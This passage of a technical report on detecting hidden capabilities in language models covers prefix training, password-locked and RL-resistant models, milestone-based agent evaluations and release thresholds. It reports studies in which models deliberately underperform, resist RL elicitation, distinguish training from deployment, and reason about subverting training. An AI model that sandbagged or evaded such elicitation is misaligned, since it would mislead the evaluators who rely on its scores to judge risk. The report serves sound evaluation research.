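In the bottom row, the tested model gained 44 points and the comparison model gained 10. The comparison model's gain covers whatever the training taught it, including ordinary benefits such as a better answer format. With one attempt at each of 200 held-out tasks, the 95% interval for the 34-point difference runs from about 25 to 43 points. The interval for the 2-point difference runs from about −8 to 12, so a small hidden capability is still possible there. Neither interval includes random variation between training runs, which the evaluator can measure only by training each model several times.

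The subtraction assumes that the training teaches both models equally well. If the comparison model is smaller and learns more slowly, the tested model will gain more even if it had no hidden capability.

Now suppose that every server in both sets has the same badly configured backup program, and both models learn to exploit it from the expert's openings. The tested model reaches 46% on the held-out servers and the comparison model reaches 44%. The difference is 2 points whether or not the tested model already knew how to exploit the program, so the evaluator can no longer detect a hidden capability. Without a comparison model, an evaluator could mistake a rise from 2% to 46% on servers the model never trained on for evidence of a broad hidden ability, when the expert may have taught all of it.

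Changing the names and details of the tasks doesn't fix this. The sports-league and friendship problems that Setlur and colleagues used look unrelated, but both rest on the same result about networks. The evaluator should therefore list the key steps in each solution and split the tasks by step. A large gain in the comparison model suggests that the two sets still overlap.

Finding a suitable comparison model may be the hardest part. A laboratory could try to remove the capability from a copy of the tested model, but might only hide it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, cite work by Lee and colleagues in which a few steps of training brought back capabilities that such methods were supposed to have removed. Taylor and colleagues knew of no reliable way to verify that a model had really lost an ability,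 so they left out a task for any supposedly harmless model whose score on it had dropped by more than five points. Training a second model from scratch on data without the relevant material would be more convincing, but much more expensive.

### Training on some facts and testing others

The cleanest way to avoid shared steps is to train on some facts and test on others that nobody could work out from them. Suppose an evaluator has 400 four-option questions about separate facts in biology. The evaluator trains the model on a random half, with prefixes, and tests it on the other half without them. If its score on the untrained half rises from 25%, which is what guessing gives, to 70%, the training can't have supplied those answers. Correcting for guesses gives an estimate of how many it knows:

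share known = (score − 25%) / 75%

Here that is 60%. A comparison model is still useful, because some of the rise could come from learning the format or noticing that the right option tends to be the longest. If the comparison model rises to 31%, these effects account for about 8 of the 60 points.

Donoway and colleagues analyse how many examples it takes to teach a task that has many separate parts. If each example shows one of *n* ideas, chosen at random, the average number needed to show all of them is:

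*n* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)

For 50 ideas, that is about 225 examples. A model that uses all 50 ideas correctly after 20 examples must have had at least 30 of them already, provided no idea follows from the others.

This test works better for knowledge than for skills. An evaluator can choose break-ins that depend on flaws in unrelated programs, but habits such as reading error messages carefully help with all of them. A negative result is also weak evidence, because a model could stop hiding the facts it was trained on but keep hiding others, and it would then score the same as a model that never knew the others.

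### Password-locked models

To check such inferences, researchers need models with a known hidden capability, and the surest way to get them is to hide the capability themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password measures how much capability there is to recover. They then tried to recover that capability without the password and tested the models on held-out problems.

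Imitating good solutions worked very well. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and maths, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Training on one easily recognisable type of problem could also unlock other types, and sometimes capabilities locked with a different password. Without good demonstrations, the team started from poor ones and used RL to reward better answers, which recovered most of the performance as long as the poor demonstrations were good enough.

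The closest result to a test on independent facts comes from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of the hidden performance with a few hundred examples, and measured the recovery on about 3,000 other questions. Most MMLU questions test separate facts, so a few hundred of them couldn't have taught the answers to the rest. The examples therefore seem to have released knowledge the models already had. But these models had one general habit of imitating a weak model whenever the password was missing. Breaking that habit on a few questions could break it on all of them, which may not happen with a model that chooses what to hide case by case.

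### The same training for models that hide nothing

Taylor and colleagues also gave the same training to models that weren't hiding any capability. In their experiment, a red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a blue team had to identify those two. One, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on many kinds of task unless it received a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges.

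The blue team classified one of the five models correctly without training them. It then trained some of them on a single correct solution by a stronger model, which exposed Cedar's hidden capability, but it still classified only two correctly. It ran out of time before it could train Oak on a hacking challenge. When the researchers did that training after the experiment, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

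Oak's password, however, raised its score by only 13 points. Unless the password left some ability locked, about 22 of the 35 points were not hidden capability, and counting them would overestimate Oak's hidden capability almost threefold.

Some of the harmless models gained too. Baobab rose by 10 points on hard science questions, and the blue team wrongly kept it under suspicion. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the blue team knew to be harmless, rose by 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. The blue team probably overstated all these gains, because it trained each model repeatedly on the same solution and kept whichever version scored highest on the evaluation. Chance fluctuations could therefore only raise the reported gain. An evaluator should choose when to stop training on one set of tasks and measure the gain on another.

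Tests on tasks other than the trained ones gave mixed results. After training on a solved science question, Cedar gained 17 points on the hacking challenges and 41 on tic-tac-toe. A science solution can hardly teach hacking, so this is much better evidence that training released a hidden capability than a gain on the trained task would be. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 10 points on the reasoning tasks after training on a programming solution, the same as after training on a reasoning solution, so small gains on unrelated tasks don't indicate that a model was hiding capability.

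Training on other tasks barely improved Oak's hacking. The blue team had tried this during the experiment and took the lack of improvement as a sign that Oak was harmless. A model that hides one narrow capability can look exactly like a model that lacks it until the evaluator trains the model on that capability, and this training may also teach the capability.

### Locked models that resist reinforcement learning

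Training from prefixes uses RL, so it matters whether RL can bring out a hidden capability. Jang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to follow strategies for failing deliberately, then tried to recover its performance with RL.

| Task | How the model underperformed | Result of RL |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench (fast code for graphics chips) | Followed instructions in the prompt | Normal performance within 100 steps |
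| KernelBench | Trained to do badly | Still well below normal after 500 steps |
| WMDP-Bio (questions on hazardous biology) | Chose a wrong answer | Rose from 25% to over 50% |
| WMDP-Bio | Chose the shortest answer | No improvement |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | Wrote subtle bugs, after 40 steps of locking | Rose to two or three times its starting score |
| BigCodeBench | Wrote subtle bugs, after 180 steps of locking | Little or no improvement |
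| WMDP-Bio with a search tool | Searched for the wrong things | Accuracy fell |

The shortest-answer model resisted RL even though it followed its rule only 80% of the time, while the wrong-answer model followed its rule 95% of the time and did not resist. Jang and colleagues conclude that the type of strategy matters more than how reliably the model follows it. A model that always picks the same option for a given question earns the same reward on every attempt, so RL has no differences in reward to learn from.

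The BigCodeBench and search-tool models underperformed only when they saw a cue. For the BigCodeBench model, the cue was a line of code that loads the AI Security Institute's testing software. The model passed about 65% of the programming tests without the cue and about 20% with it, so it clearly had the ability. *Resisting RL Elicitation of Biosecurity Capabilities*, an earlier paper on the biology experiments, reports that resistance can fail under some conditions and that the models often reasoned openly about subverting the training.

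Jang and colleagues also ran the same RL on the ordinary, unlocked Qwen3-14B. It improved in the search-tool experiment, which shows that the training worked on a model that wasn't resisting. Measuring how much the training teaches requires a model that lacks the capability, like the comparison model described earlier.

Training on worked examples succeeded where RL had failed. With the cue present, ten steps raised the search-tool model from 80% to 98%. Because this model looked up its answers, it mainly had to recover good search habits, so the result provides little evidence about hidden biological knowledge. The two BigCodeBench models recovered to their normal level in about 80 and 100 steps. Their worked examples were filtered for quality and came from Qwen3-4B, a smaller model in the same family.

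### Imitating a weaker supervisor, then reinforcement learning

A weak teacher makes it easier to rule out newly taught skills, because a model can't copy skills that its teacher lacks. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb...* describes a 2026 test of this idea on harder tasks by Ryd and colleagues, from the MATS research programme, Redwood Research, the University of Oxford and Anthropic. They trained gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers, up to 90% of the time, to Olympiad maths, science and programming questions. A second team then tried to recover its normal performance using ten verified solutions and help from two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-8B.

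| Training | Share of normal performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Imitation of GPT-4o-mini | 85–94% |
| Imitation of Llama 3.1-8B, on maths | 40% |
| Imitation of ten verified solutions | 83–99% |
| RL alone | No real gain in nearly all runs on maths |
| Imitation of a weak model, then RL | 88–99% |

RL alone failed in two ways. When a weak model judged the answers, gpt-oss-120b learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. When the team used only the ten verified solutions, the model almost never gave a correct answer, so RL had almost nothing to reinforce. Training the model to imitate the weak model first stopped it from habitually answering wrongly, and it then produced enough correct answers for RL to work.

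Llama 3.1-8B could hardly have taught gpt-oss-120b to solve Olympiad problems at the larger model's normal level. Most of that recovery must have come from what gpt-oss-120b could already do, although RL may have added something. An evaluator could likewise take prefixes from a model that can't solve the tasks. These prefixes would sometimes be wrong, but they couldn't contain much of the solution.

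The recovery depended on the model being unable to tell training from real use. When Ryd and colleagues gave it clues to the difference, the share recovered with the weakest supervisor fell from 88% to 36% on maths and from 99% to 60% on science. In some runs, RL partly undid the earlier progress because the model learned to answer correctly in training while keeping its ability to underperform elsewhere. A prefix could be such a clue, but gradually shortening it to nothing and including some unprefixed attempts throughout should make training harder to distinguish from real use.

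### What locked models can show about prefixes

These experiments recovered hidden capabilities with complete solutions or ordinary RL. They did not train a locked model to continue from prefixes and then test it without prefixes.

Two studies gave the model the beginning of an answer, but only as a form of prompting. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared ways of recovering hidden capabilities from password-locked models. They report in their summary that training worked best, while showing the model examples or writing the start of its answer worked "okay".

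Kane and colleagues made five pairs of models. In each pair, one model had a hidden behaviour, such as ignoring obvious risks in a user's plan, and the other did not. They tried five ways of planting text at the start of an answer, and the planted text drew out the behaviour about equally often in both models. This is a reason not to treat a high aided score as a sign of hiding, though the result may not apply to the opening of a correct solution, which differs from text meant to coax a model into bad behaviour.

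The experiments on locked models show that RL can fail to unlock a capability the model certainly has, and that imitating a few correct solutions can unlock it on problems the model has never seen. They don't show that training with prefixes would do the same. Imitating a full solution trains the model on the opening, but prefix training masks the opening, so a locked model could learn to finish well and still choose a bad opening when unaided.

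Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a capability if it performs well on some reasonable prompt that doesn't itself provide the capability. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. An expert's prefix can fall anywhere between these two. The experiments on locked models don't address how much of the success to credit to the help, because the researchers already knew the capability was there.

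Jang and colleagues' strongly locked BigCodeBench model would suit a direct test. An evaluator could train it on half the problems with the cue present, using progressively shorter prefixes, and then test it on the other half without prefixes. For comparison, a weaker model that really scores about 20% would go through the same training. The locked model's score without the cue, about 65%, would show how much capability was hidden.

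### Fast recovery as evidence

A model that recovers within a few training steps may already have had the capability, and there is good evidence for some version of this. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that a few bits from a single example can unlock much of a model's maximum performance when the capability is already there. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap it studied.

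Donoway and colleagues turn the idea into a measure called excess description length (EDL). The trainer records how badly the model predicts each correct answer just before training on it, adds up these losses, and subtracts what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

EDL = (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example *n*) − *n* × (average loss of the finished model on new examples)

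Suppose a model trains on 100 four-option questions. Its loss is 2 bits per question if it guesses and 0.2 bits if it has mastered the subject. These figures are invented.

| What happens in training | Total loss on the training examples | 100 × final loss on new questions | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden capability released after five questions | 29 bits | 20 bits | 9 bits |
| New skill learned at a steady rate | 110 bits | 20 bits | 90 bits |
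| Answers memorised | 200 bits | 200 bits | 0 bits |

Memorisation scores zero because it doesn't help with new questions. Releasing a hidden capability scores low because the model needs very little information before it performs well on everything. Donoway and colleagues warn that learning the answer format can also produce a quick early improvement, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself.

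The objection is that a good prefix can also teach quickly. A model might be capable of every part of a break-in except one trick it has never seen. A single prefix that reveals the trick could raise its success rate from 0% to 80% on every task that requires it, as quickly as if the model already had the capability. Donoway and colleagues make a similar point with a model that has many candidate rules, where one well-chosen example can settle which rule is right. They use this to illustrate elicitation, because the right rule was already among the model's candidates, but an expert's prefix can also introduce a rule that wasn't.

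EDL might not reveal this. It counts the information in the answers that the model learns to predict, which excludes a masked prefix because the prefix is part of the input. An expert could therefore put the decisive idea in the prefix without adding to the total. EDL also assumes a fixed set of correct answers, so it doesn't apply directly to RL.

Experiments with prefixes support the objection. On the artificial digit task that Amani and colleagues used, the model almost certainly learned a new rule, and gradually shortening the prefixes taught it more than 20 times faster than training on all prefix lengths at once. The number of training steps alone therefore can't show whether a model learned a new capability or stopped hiding one it already had.

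Learning speed is more informative when compared with that of a model that lacks the capability and trains on the same prefixes. Kane and colleagues found that such comparisons work best when training can change only part of the model. They trained pairs of models, one with a hidden behaviour and one without, on 450 blatant examples of that behaviour, adjusting only a random fraction of the trainable parameters. For most behaviours, the model that already had the behaviour showed the largest lead when the fraction was between 3% and 10%. When the fraction was too small, neither model learned anything, and when it was too large, both learned the behaviour and the lead disappeared. Prefix training that adjusts every weight for hundreds of steps may therefore erase the difference an evaluator is looking for.

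Where no comparison model exists, the evaluator can compare different lessons for the same model. Kane and colleagues did this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which occasionally claims to have run code it hasn't run. For this behaviour, adjusting 5% of the parameters produced 64% of the effect of adjusting all of them. It produced none of the effect for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search had found in the model. For a capability test, the evaluator could write equally helpful prefixes for a skill the model certainly lacks, such as programming in a newly invented language, and compare how quickly the model learns each skill. Matching the two skills for difficulty would be hard, and a poor match would make the easier one look like something the model could already do.

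Kane and colleagues' method has so far distinguished models by how readily they show behaviours they are all capable of, which is easier than finding out whether a model can do something at all. Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method gives false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour.

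## Dangerous-capability tests that start the agent partway through a task

Evaluators also give models a head start in tests that involve no training. Many dangerous capabilities belong to agents, which are language models running in software that lets them issue commands and see the results. An agent can fail a long task before reaching the part the test is meant to measure. For example, if an agent never logs in to the practice network, the evaluator learns nothing about whether it can write an exploit. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a paper on security agents, therefore examines whether the agent reached the state required to use the tested capability.

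One remedy is for evaluators to start the agent partway through the task, from a prepared state. This state is a prefix made of completed work, such as installed software, saved files, open accounts and a record of earlier commands.

### The milestone method

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind used prepared states in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Their milestone method splits a long task into stages that the agent must pass in a fixed order. The evaluators start the agent several times at the beginning of each stage, with all earlier stages complete, and record how often it passes. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, express the resulting estimate as a product:

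estimated unaided score = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Here *q*₁ is the success rate at the first milestone, *q*₂ is the success rate at the second once the first is complete, and so on. In this invented example, the agent must set up a language model on a rented server.

| Milestone | Already done for the agent | Passes this milestone | Finishes the whole task from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rent a server | Nothing | 60% | 0.54% |
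| 2. Install the software | Milestone 1 | 50% | 0.9% |
| 3. Fix a fault that stops the model loading | Milestones 1 and 2 | 2% | 1.8% |
| 4. Start the model | Milestones 1 to 3 | 90% | 90% |

Multiplying the four rates gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.0054, or about one success in 185 runs. An evaluator who tested only the fourth milestone would report 90%, which is 167 times the unaided success rate. The last column gives the success rate at each prefix length, with one value per milestone. The jump from 1.8% to 90% shows that most of the difficulty is in fixing the fault.

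Complete runs would reveal much less for the same effort. Out of 100, about 30 would reach the third milestone and, on average, fewer than one would get past it. The chance that none would finish is 58%, and the evaluator would learn almost nothing about the fourth milestone. Running the agent 100 times at each milestone roughly halves the typical error, from 0.73 to 0.39 percentage points, and takes about the same effort if each milestone is about a quarter of the work. Højmark and colleagues prove that splitting a task this way never makes the estimate more variable, provided the agent must pass the milestones in order.

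### A clean sheet on "Implement paper"

Phuong and colleagues applied the method to self-proliferation. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on an open-weight model, defines this as an agent's ability to set up goal-directed agents on other machines and acquire resources such as computing power to keep them running.

One of the tasks, "Implement paper", had four milestones. Phuong and colleagues ran Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra ten times from a prepared state at each milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models failed every run. Newer models have replaced both, but the result is still a useful example of how evaluators reason from failures.

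Phuong and colleagues treated every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely beforehand, then updated on the failures. On this reasoning, there was a 97.5% chance that the success rate for one complete run was below their reported upper bound, which was less than 1 in 2,700.

That is a strong claim to draw from 40 short runs. By the same reasoning, ten failures at one milestone are compatible with a success rate there of up to about 28%. Forty failures on the complete task would give an upper bound of about 9%, and an evaluator would need nearly 10,000 failures to lower that bound to 1 in 2,700. The short runs support a stronger claim because the milestone rates are multiplied together, so the claim depends on the four milestones being the only way to finish and on the prepared states being a fair substitute for the states an agent would reach itself.

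Google DeepMind later used some of the same tasks on Gemma 2 27B. The model passed more milestones than Gemini 1.0 Ultra had, but it still failed the easiest complete challenge, installing a Bitcoin wallet. The number of milestones passed can therefore rise even when the agent can't finish any of the tasks.

### Counting the help an expert gives

If an agent fails every run at some milestone, multiplying the observed rates gives zero, however close it came. For such cases Phuong and colleagues had a second method, called expert best-of-N, which measures how much help the agent needs:

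1. At each step, sample several possible next actions from the model.
2. Sort them from most to least probable under the model.
3. Have an expert pick the first action on the list that looks likely to make progress.
4. Carry out that action and repeat until the run ends.
5. Charge log₂(*i* × (*i* + 1)) bits for each choice, where *i* is the action's position on the list.

Picking the action in position 1 counts as 1 bit, position 2 as 2.6 bits and position 3 as 3.6 bits. If an expert picks positions 1, 1, 3 and 2 over four steps, the total is about 8.2 bits, which corresponds to an estimated success rate of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6, or one in 288.

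Unlike the bits of help in a text prefix, these bits depend only on the action's position on the list. Even if every action on the list would work, the expert has to pick one, and the formula counts at least 1 bit for that choice. A task with 20 trivial steps therefore adds up to at least 20 bits, so the estimated chance of success is at most about one in a million, even for an agent that would almost always succeed.

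Højmark and colleagues use this flaw to argue that no formula can reliably convert the bits into a success rate. They imagine adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", until it has as many bits as a hard task. The two tasks would still have very different success rates.

The formula can also err in the other direction. Suppose the model proposes the only useful action once in 10,000 samples. About one list of 16 samples in 625 will contain it. When it appears, the formula assigns it at most 8.1 bits, as if its probability were at least one in 272. An evaluator who averages only the runs in which the expert found a way forward would then greatly overestimate the agent.

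As a last resort, Phuong and colleagues used the probability that the model assigns to a complete human-written solution. This is the single-prefix lower bound with the whole solution as the prefix.

### Both estimates against measured success

Højmark and colleagues checked the milestone and expert-help methods on ten harmless tasks that agents could complete often enough to measure their success rate directly. The tasks involved using a command line, running Python code and solving logic or maths problems, and had two to eight milestones each. GPT-4o attempted six of them and GPT-3.5 Turbo the other four.

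For each task, the team ran the agent 100 times from start to finish and 100 times at each milestone. They graded the complete runs in two ways. Strict grading required the correct answer at every milestone, in order, while final-answer grading counted only the last answer. For the expert-help estimate, they made three runs per task with 16 possible actions at each step, and left out runs that failed even with the expert's help.

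| Task | Measured, final answer only | Measured, strict grading | Milestone estimate | Expert-help estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Debugging | 40% | 30% | 36.4% | 5.0% |
| Marathon pace | 25% | 20% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 72% | 66.6% | 13.8% |
| Secret Santa | 48% | 38% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 46% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Food sales | 95% | 73% | 76.9% | 5.5% |
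| Fibonacci square | 29% | 27% | 24.8% | 1.7% |
| Freon volume | 91% | 58% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |
| Average | 58% | 46% | 44% | 3% |

A raw success rate from a late milestone can make an agent look more capable than it is. But when Højmark and colleagues converted the aided results into estimates of unaided success, both methods gave estimates below the measured final-answer rate on all ten tasks.

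The expert-help estimates were the worst. In the repeated-doubling task, the agent submits the number 1, doubles it, submits the result and so on through eight milestones. The agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert-help estimate was 0.4%. The formula counts at least 1 bit for each choice, and eight choices at that minimum give 1 in 256, or about 0.4%, so the minimum probably explains the whole error.

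The milestone estimates were much closer, but on seven tasks the measured final-answer rate was still above the upper end of the estimate's 97.5% interval. On two of those, the Collatz and marathon tasks, the gap was less than two percentage points, which sampling error in 100 complete runs could explain.

Most of the remaining error comes from runs that reached the right final answer without passing every milestone as planned. On average, the milestone estimates were about 14 points below the final-answer rate but only about 2 points below the strict rate. The other 12 points are successes that strict grading didn't count. Some of those runs took another route. On one maths problem, for instance, the agent worked in marathons per hour instead of the expected kilometres per hour. Other runs solved a stage but failed to submit the intermediate answer properly.

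Højmark and colleagues chose tasks whose steps have a natural order, and they expect larger errors on realistic tasks. An agent could fix several bugs in a large program in many different orders. Setting up a Bitcoin wallet suits the method better because the agent has to download the software before creating a wallet, and create a wallet before generating an address.

The experiment doesn't show how accurate the estimates are when success is truly rare, since even the hardest task had a 3% success rate. The milestone estimate for that task was 30 times too low, but that is only one task. The experiment also provides little evidence about human-prepared states, because the team usually started later milestones from the agent's own successful runs. It mainly tested whether multiplying the milestone success rates gives the right answer.

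Højmark and colleagues recommended borrowing better methods from the study of rare events, and Liu and colleagues' method of copying promising partial answers is one such method. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts another, adaptive multilevel splitting, which works towards a rare event through a series of less rare ones. The adapted version uses the model's internal activations and returned false zeros less often. The paper also proposes a way of scoring estimates that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates, which would suit dangerous-capability tests.

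### What a failed attempt erases

The bound on "Implement paper" applies to one complete run, but a deployed agent or an attacker could try many times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the risk over many attempts depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

They count each try at one milestone as one attempt. Under full reset, any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, as might happen if a defender noticed each failed intrusion and rebuilt the network. Under full retention, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed and loses only the attempt, as when a failed command leaves the software it has already installed intact. If the agent passes each of *k* milestones with the same small probability *p*, its chance of finishing within a large number of attempts *B* is roughly:

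full reset: *B* × *p*^*k*

full retention: (*B* × *p*)^*k* / (1 × 2 × … × *k*)

These approximations hold only while the chance of finishing is small. With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the risk under full reset but multiplies it by about 16 under full retention.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues then wanted to use the "Implement paper" failures to claim, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent had at most a 1% chance of finishing within a given number of attempts. If the agent passed each milestone 8.8% of the time, 40 failures in a row would have a probability of 2.5%, so the record can't rule out pass rates that high. The table shows the largest number of attempts for which the claim holds. The middle row applies the paper's general formula to a case the paper doesn't report.

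| What a failure erases | Attempts covered |
|---|---|
| All progress | 169 |
| Progress since the last save point, with one save point after milestone 2 | 20 |
| Only the attempt itself | 10 |

A computer-assisted proof raises the first figure to 185, while the last is exact. Counting complete runs instead of attempts, full reset allows 166.

Suppose the agent's true pass rate at each milestone is 8.8%. After 169 attempts, its chance of finishing is less than 1% under full reset and more than 99.9% under full retention. An evaluator who reports the 40 failures without specifying which case applies omits the information a reader most needs to judge the risk.

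Extra testing helps much less when agents keep their progress. With 20 failures at each milestone instead of ten, the number of attempts covered rises from 169 to 2,427 under full reset, but only from 10 to 19 under full retention. With six milestones and ten failures at each, the number is 222,455 under full reset and 31 under full retention. Splitting the task into more milestones can therefore make the same kind of record look far more reassuring under full reset. However, smaller milestones are also easier to pass, so an agent with some ability is less likely to fail them all.

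The calculation puts the success rate of one complete run below about 1 in 16,600, compared with the 1 in 2,700 that Phuong and colleagues got from the same failures. The figures differ because the calculation uses a different statistical standard for treating uncertainty, so the lower one isn't evidence that the models were safer.

### Prepared states and the agent's own states

Under either reset rule, the calculation assumes that success rates from prepared states are at least as high as those from states the agent reaches on its own. This has to hold after every possible history, including earlier failures and anything the agent remembers. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and point out that the test doesn't check it.

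A prepared state can inflate an agent's score by replacing its own poor work with good work. On the agent-script task, only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, and those runs left behind poor scripts. Starting the second milestone from these scripts gave an estimated overall success rate of 0.1%. Starting it from a human-written solution instead raised the estimate to 4.3%, higher than either measured rate. The figures imply that the agent passed the second milestone about 60% of the time from the human's script but only 1% or 2% of the time from its own.

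A prepared state can also handicap an agent, because the agent misses what it would have learned in the earlier steps. An agent that set up a server itself may remember where it saved a password, which commands failed and why it chose one program over another. If it starts from a server that a human set up, it may spend its limited steps finding these things out. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) recommends that evaluators specify in advance what each starting point includes: the state of the computer, the history the agent can see, any information revealed to it, and the resources it has for that stage.

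When the goal is an upper bound on risk, erring toward flattering states is safer, because they raise the measured rates and make the bound too cautious, whereas handicapping states make it too low. When the goal is to show that an agent can do the task, flattering states are the riskier error, because they could lead an evaluator to credit the agent with a human's work.

The assumption can fail even if the test perfectly copies the agent's own states. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example with two milestones in which success on every attempt depends on one hidden factor. Suppose an agent adopts the right general approach in 10% of its runs, and succeeds only when it does. If every test starts the agent afresh, each milestone has a measured success rate of 10%, and multiplying gives 1%. But in a full run, an agent that passes the first milestone has already adopted the right approach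 and will pass the second, so its true chance of finishing is 10%. The assumption also fails if an agent learns from its failed attempts, since it can't do that across separate fresh runs.

An evaluator can partly check the assumption by varying who does the earlier work. *Reach or Solve?* (2026) developed checkpoint handoff, which does this to compare two versions of an agent. One version acts first, and another takes over from the state it reached. Comparing how each version continues from its own state would be unfair in the paper's example, where one has left raw beef in the wrong cabinet and the other has cooked it and put it on the table. To apply the method to prepared states, an evaluator would have the same agent continue from a human's work in some runs and from its own in others.

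This check works only if the agent sometimes reaches the later milestones. In "Implement paper", neither model passed the first milestone, so neither produced any later states to compare. In that case, an evaluator could have several people prepare each state in different ways, with and without a full record of how they got there, and base the bound on the version with the highest success rate.

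## How to report capability reached only with a prefix

Starting an agent from the most helpful prepared state gives evaluators a cautious bound, but whoever decides on the model's release still has to know how much weight to give an aided score. In the invented break-in tests, the model scored 60% with an expert's openings and 0% without them. After training with those openings, it scored 35% unaided on the same tasks and 5% on held-out ones. A developer could base the release decision on the aided score, the unaided score alone, or whichever score fits the threat it is worried about.

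### The case for counting the aided score

Missing a real danger usually costs far more than raising a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that the released model poses the danger that the aided score suggests. A developer that adds safeguards it didn't need pays *F*, the cost of a false alarm. One that leaves them off when the danger is real pays *M*, the cost of a miss. Adding them is the cheaper choice on average when:

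*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the safeguards are worth having once *p* exceeds about 2%. The developer doesn't need to believe that the model could succeed alone. A skilled attacker can also write an opening, so the expert's help may be a realistic part of the test.

OpenAI has been similarly cautious about doubtful cases in general. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, explains that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. The document doesn't discuss aided scores, so it doesn't commit OpenAI to counting them.

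An aided score depends on the length of the prefix, which the evaluator chooses. Almost any model will succeed if the prefix contains all but the last line of the solution. A rule that counts aided scores without limiting the prefix would therefore flag almost every model, and the developer would not learn which ones need safeguards.

False alarms can also have serious consequences. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, if a model reaches the highest level, Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. If a halt is a fifth as bad as a miss, *p* has to exceed about 17%.

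The aided score may still understate the worst case, because another expert might write a better prefix, and a model that is hiding a capability can fail on purpose even after the prefix.

### The case for counting only unaided success

An AI system that has escaped its operators' control has to carry out every step itself. If the expert's opening contained the decisive step, the 60% score depends on help the system won't have when it acts alone.

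Some of OpenAI's thresholds fit this view. A model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention". But the same framework also has thresholds for helping novices and experts, so OpenAI doesn't hold that only unaided success matters.

A human attacker who can write the first 40% of a break-in may also be able to write the rest, in which case the model adds little danger however high its aided score is. OpenAI accounts for this in its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021.

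Anyone who counts only unaided success has to decide which unaided score to use. The original model scores 0% unaided, and a copy trained with the expert's openings scores 35%. A strict reader might reject the 35% too, because the expert's work is still in the copy's weights. Rejecting it makes sense if the laboratory releases only the original model, but not if it releases the trained copy.

The most serious weakness is that a developer who looks only at unaided success before training relies on the score that a model hiding a capability can most easily control.

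### Letting the threat decide

A developer can instead report all the scores and use the one that matches each threat. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the AI Act, applies this principle to elicitation. Under its rules, which are on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, developers that sign must at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in each risk scenario, and must test the model with tools like those it will have once deployed. OpenAI similarly aims to approximate what the adversary in its threat model could get out of the model, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what to test if it releases the weights. Neither the Code nor OpenAI's document mentions prefixes.

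Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, argue that companies' capability thresholds measure only a source of risk. They define each scenario by its actor, target and means of attack, then estimate four factors. In simplified form:

expected yearly damage = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

Benchmark scores are among the evidence used to estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. Even when a score affects only the estimated chance of success, the other factors can outweigh it. Suppose five expert teams each make ten attempts a year and succeed 60% of the time, for a total of 30 successes. Now suppose 2,000 novices each make three attempts with a model that scored 0% without a prefix. If that score comes from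 one attempt at each of 100 tasks, the true rate could be as high as 3%, which would mean about 180 successes. The novices could therefore carry out more successful attacks than the experts, although each of the experts' attacks might do more damage.

This approach lets a developer look at the results and then decide to worry about whichever threat has the most convenient score. To prevent this, the developer should name the threats, and the score it will use for each, before testing begins.

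### The same scores under three threats

The table shows which scores matter most for each threat, assuming the laboratory sells access to the original model over the internet and keeps the weights private.

| Threat | Most relevant scores | Does this actor have the prefix-trained weights? |
|---|---|---|
| A novice using the released model | 0% unaided, before training | No, unless someone publishes them |
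| An expert team that can write prefixes and train the weights | 60% aided before training; 35% and 5% unaided after training | Only if it obtains the original weights and repeats the training, or steals the trained copy |
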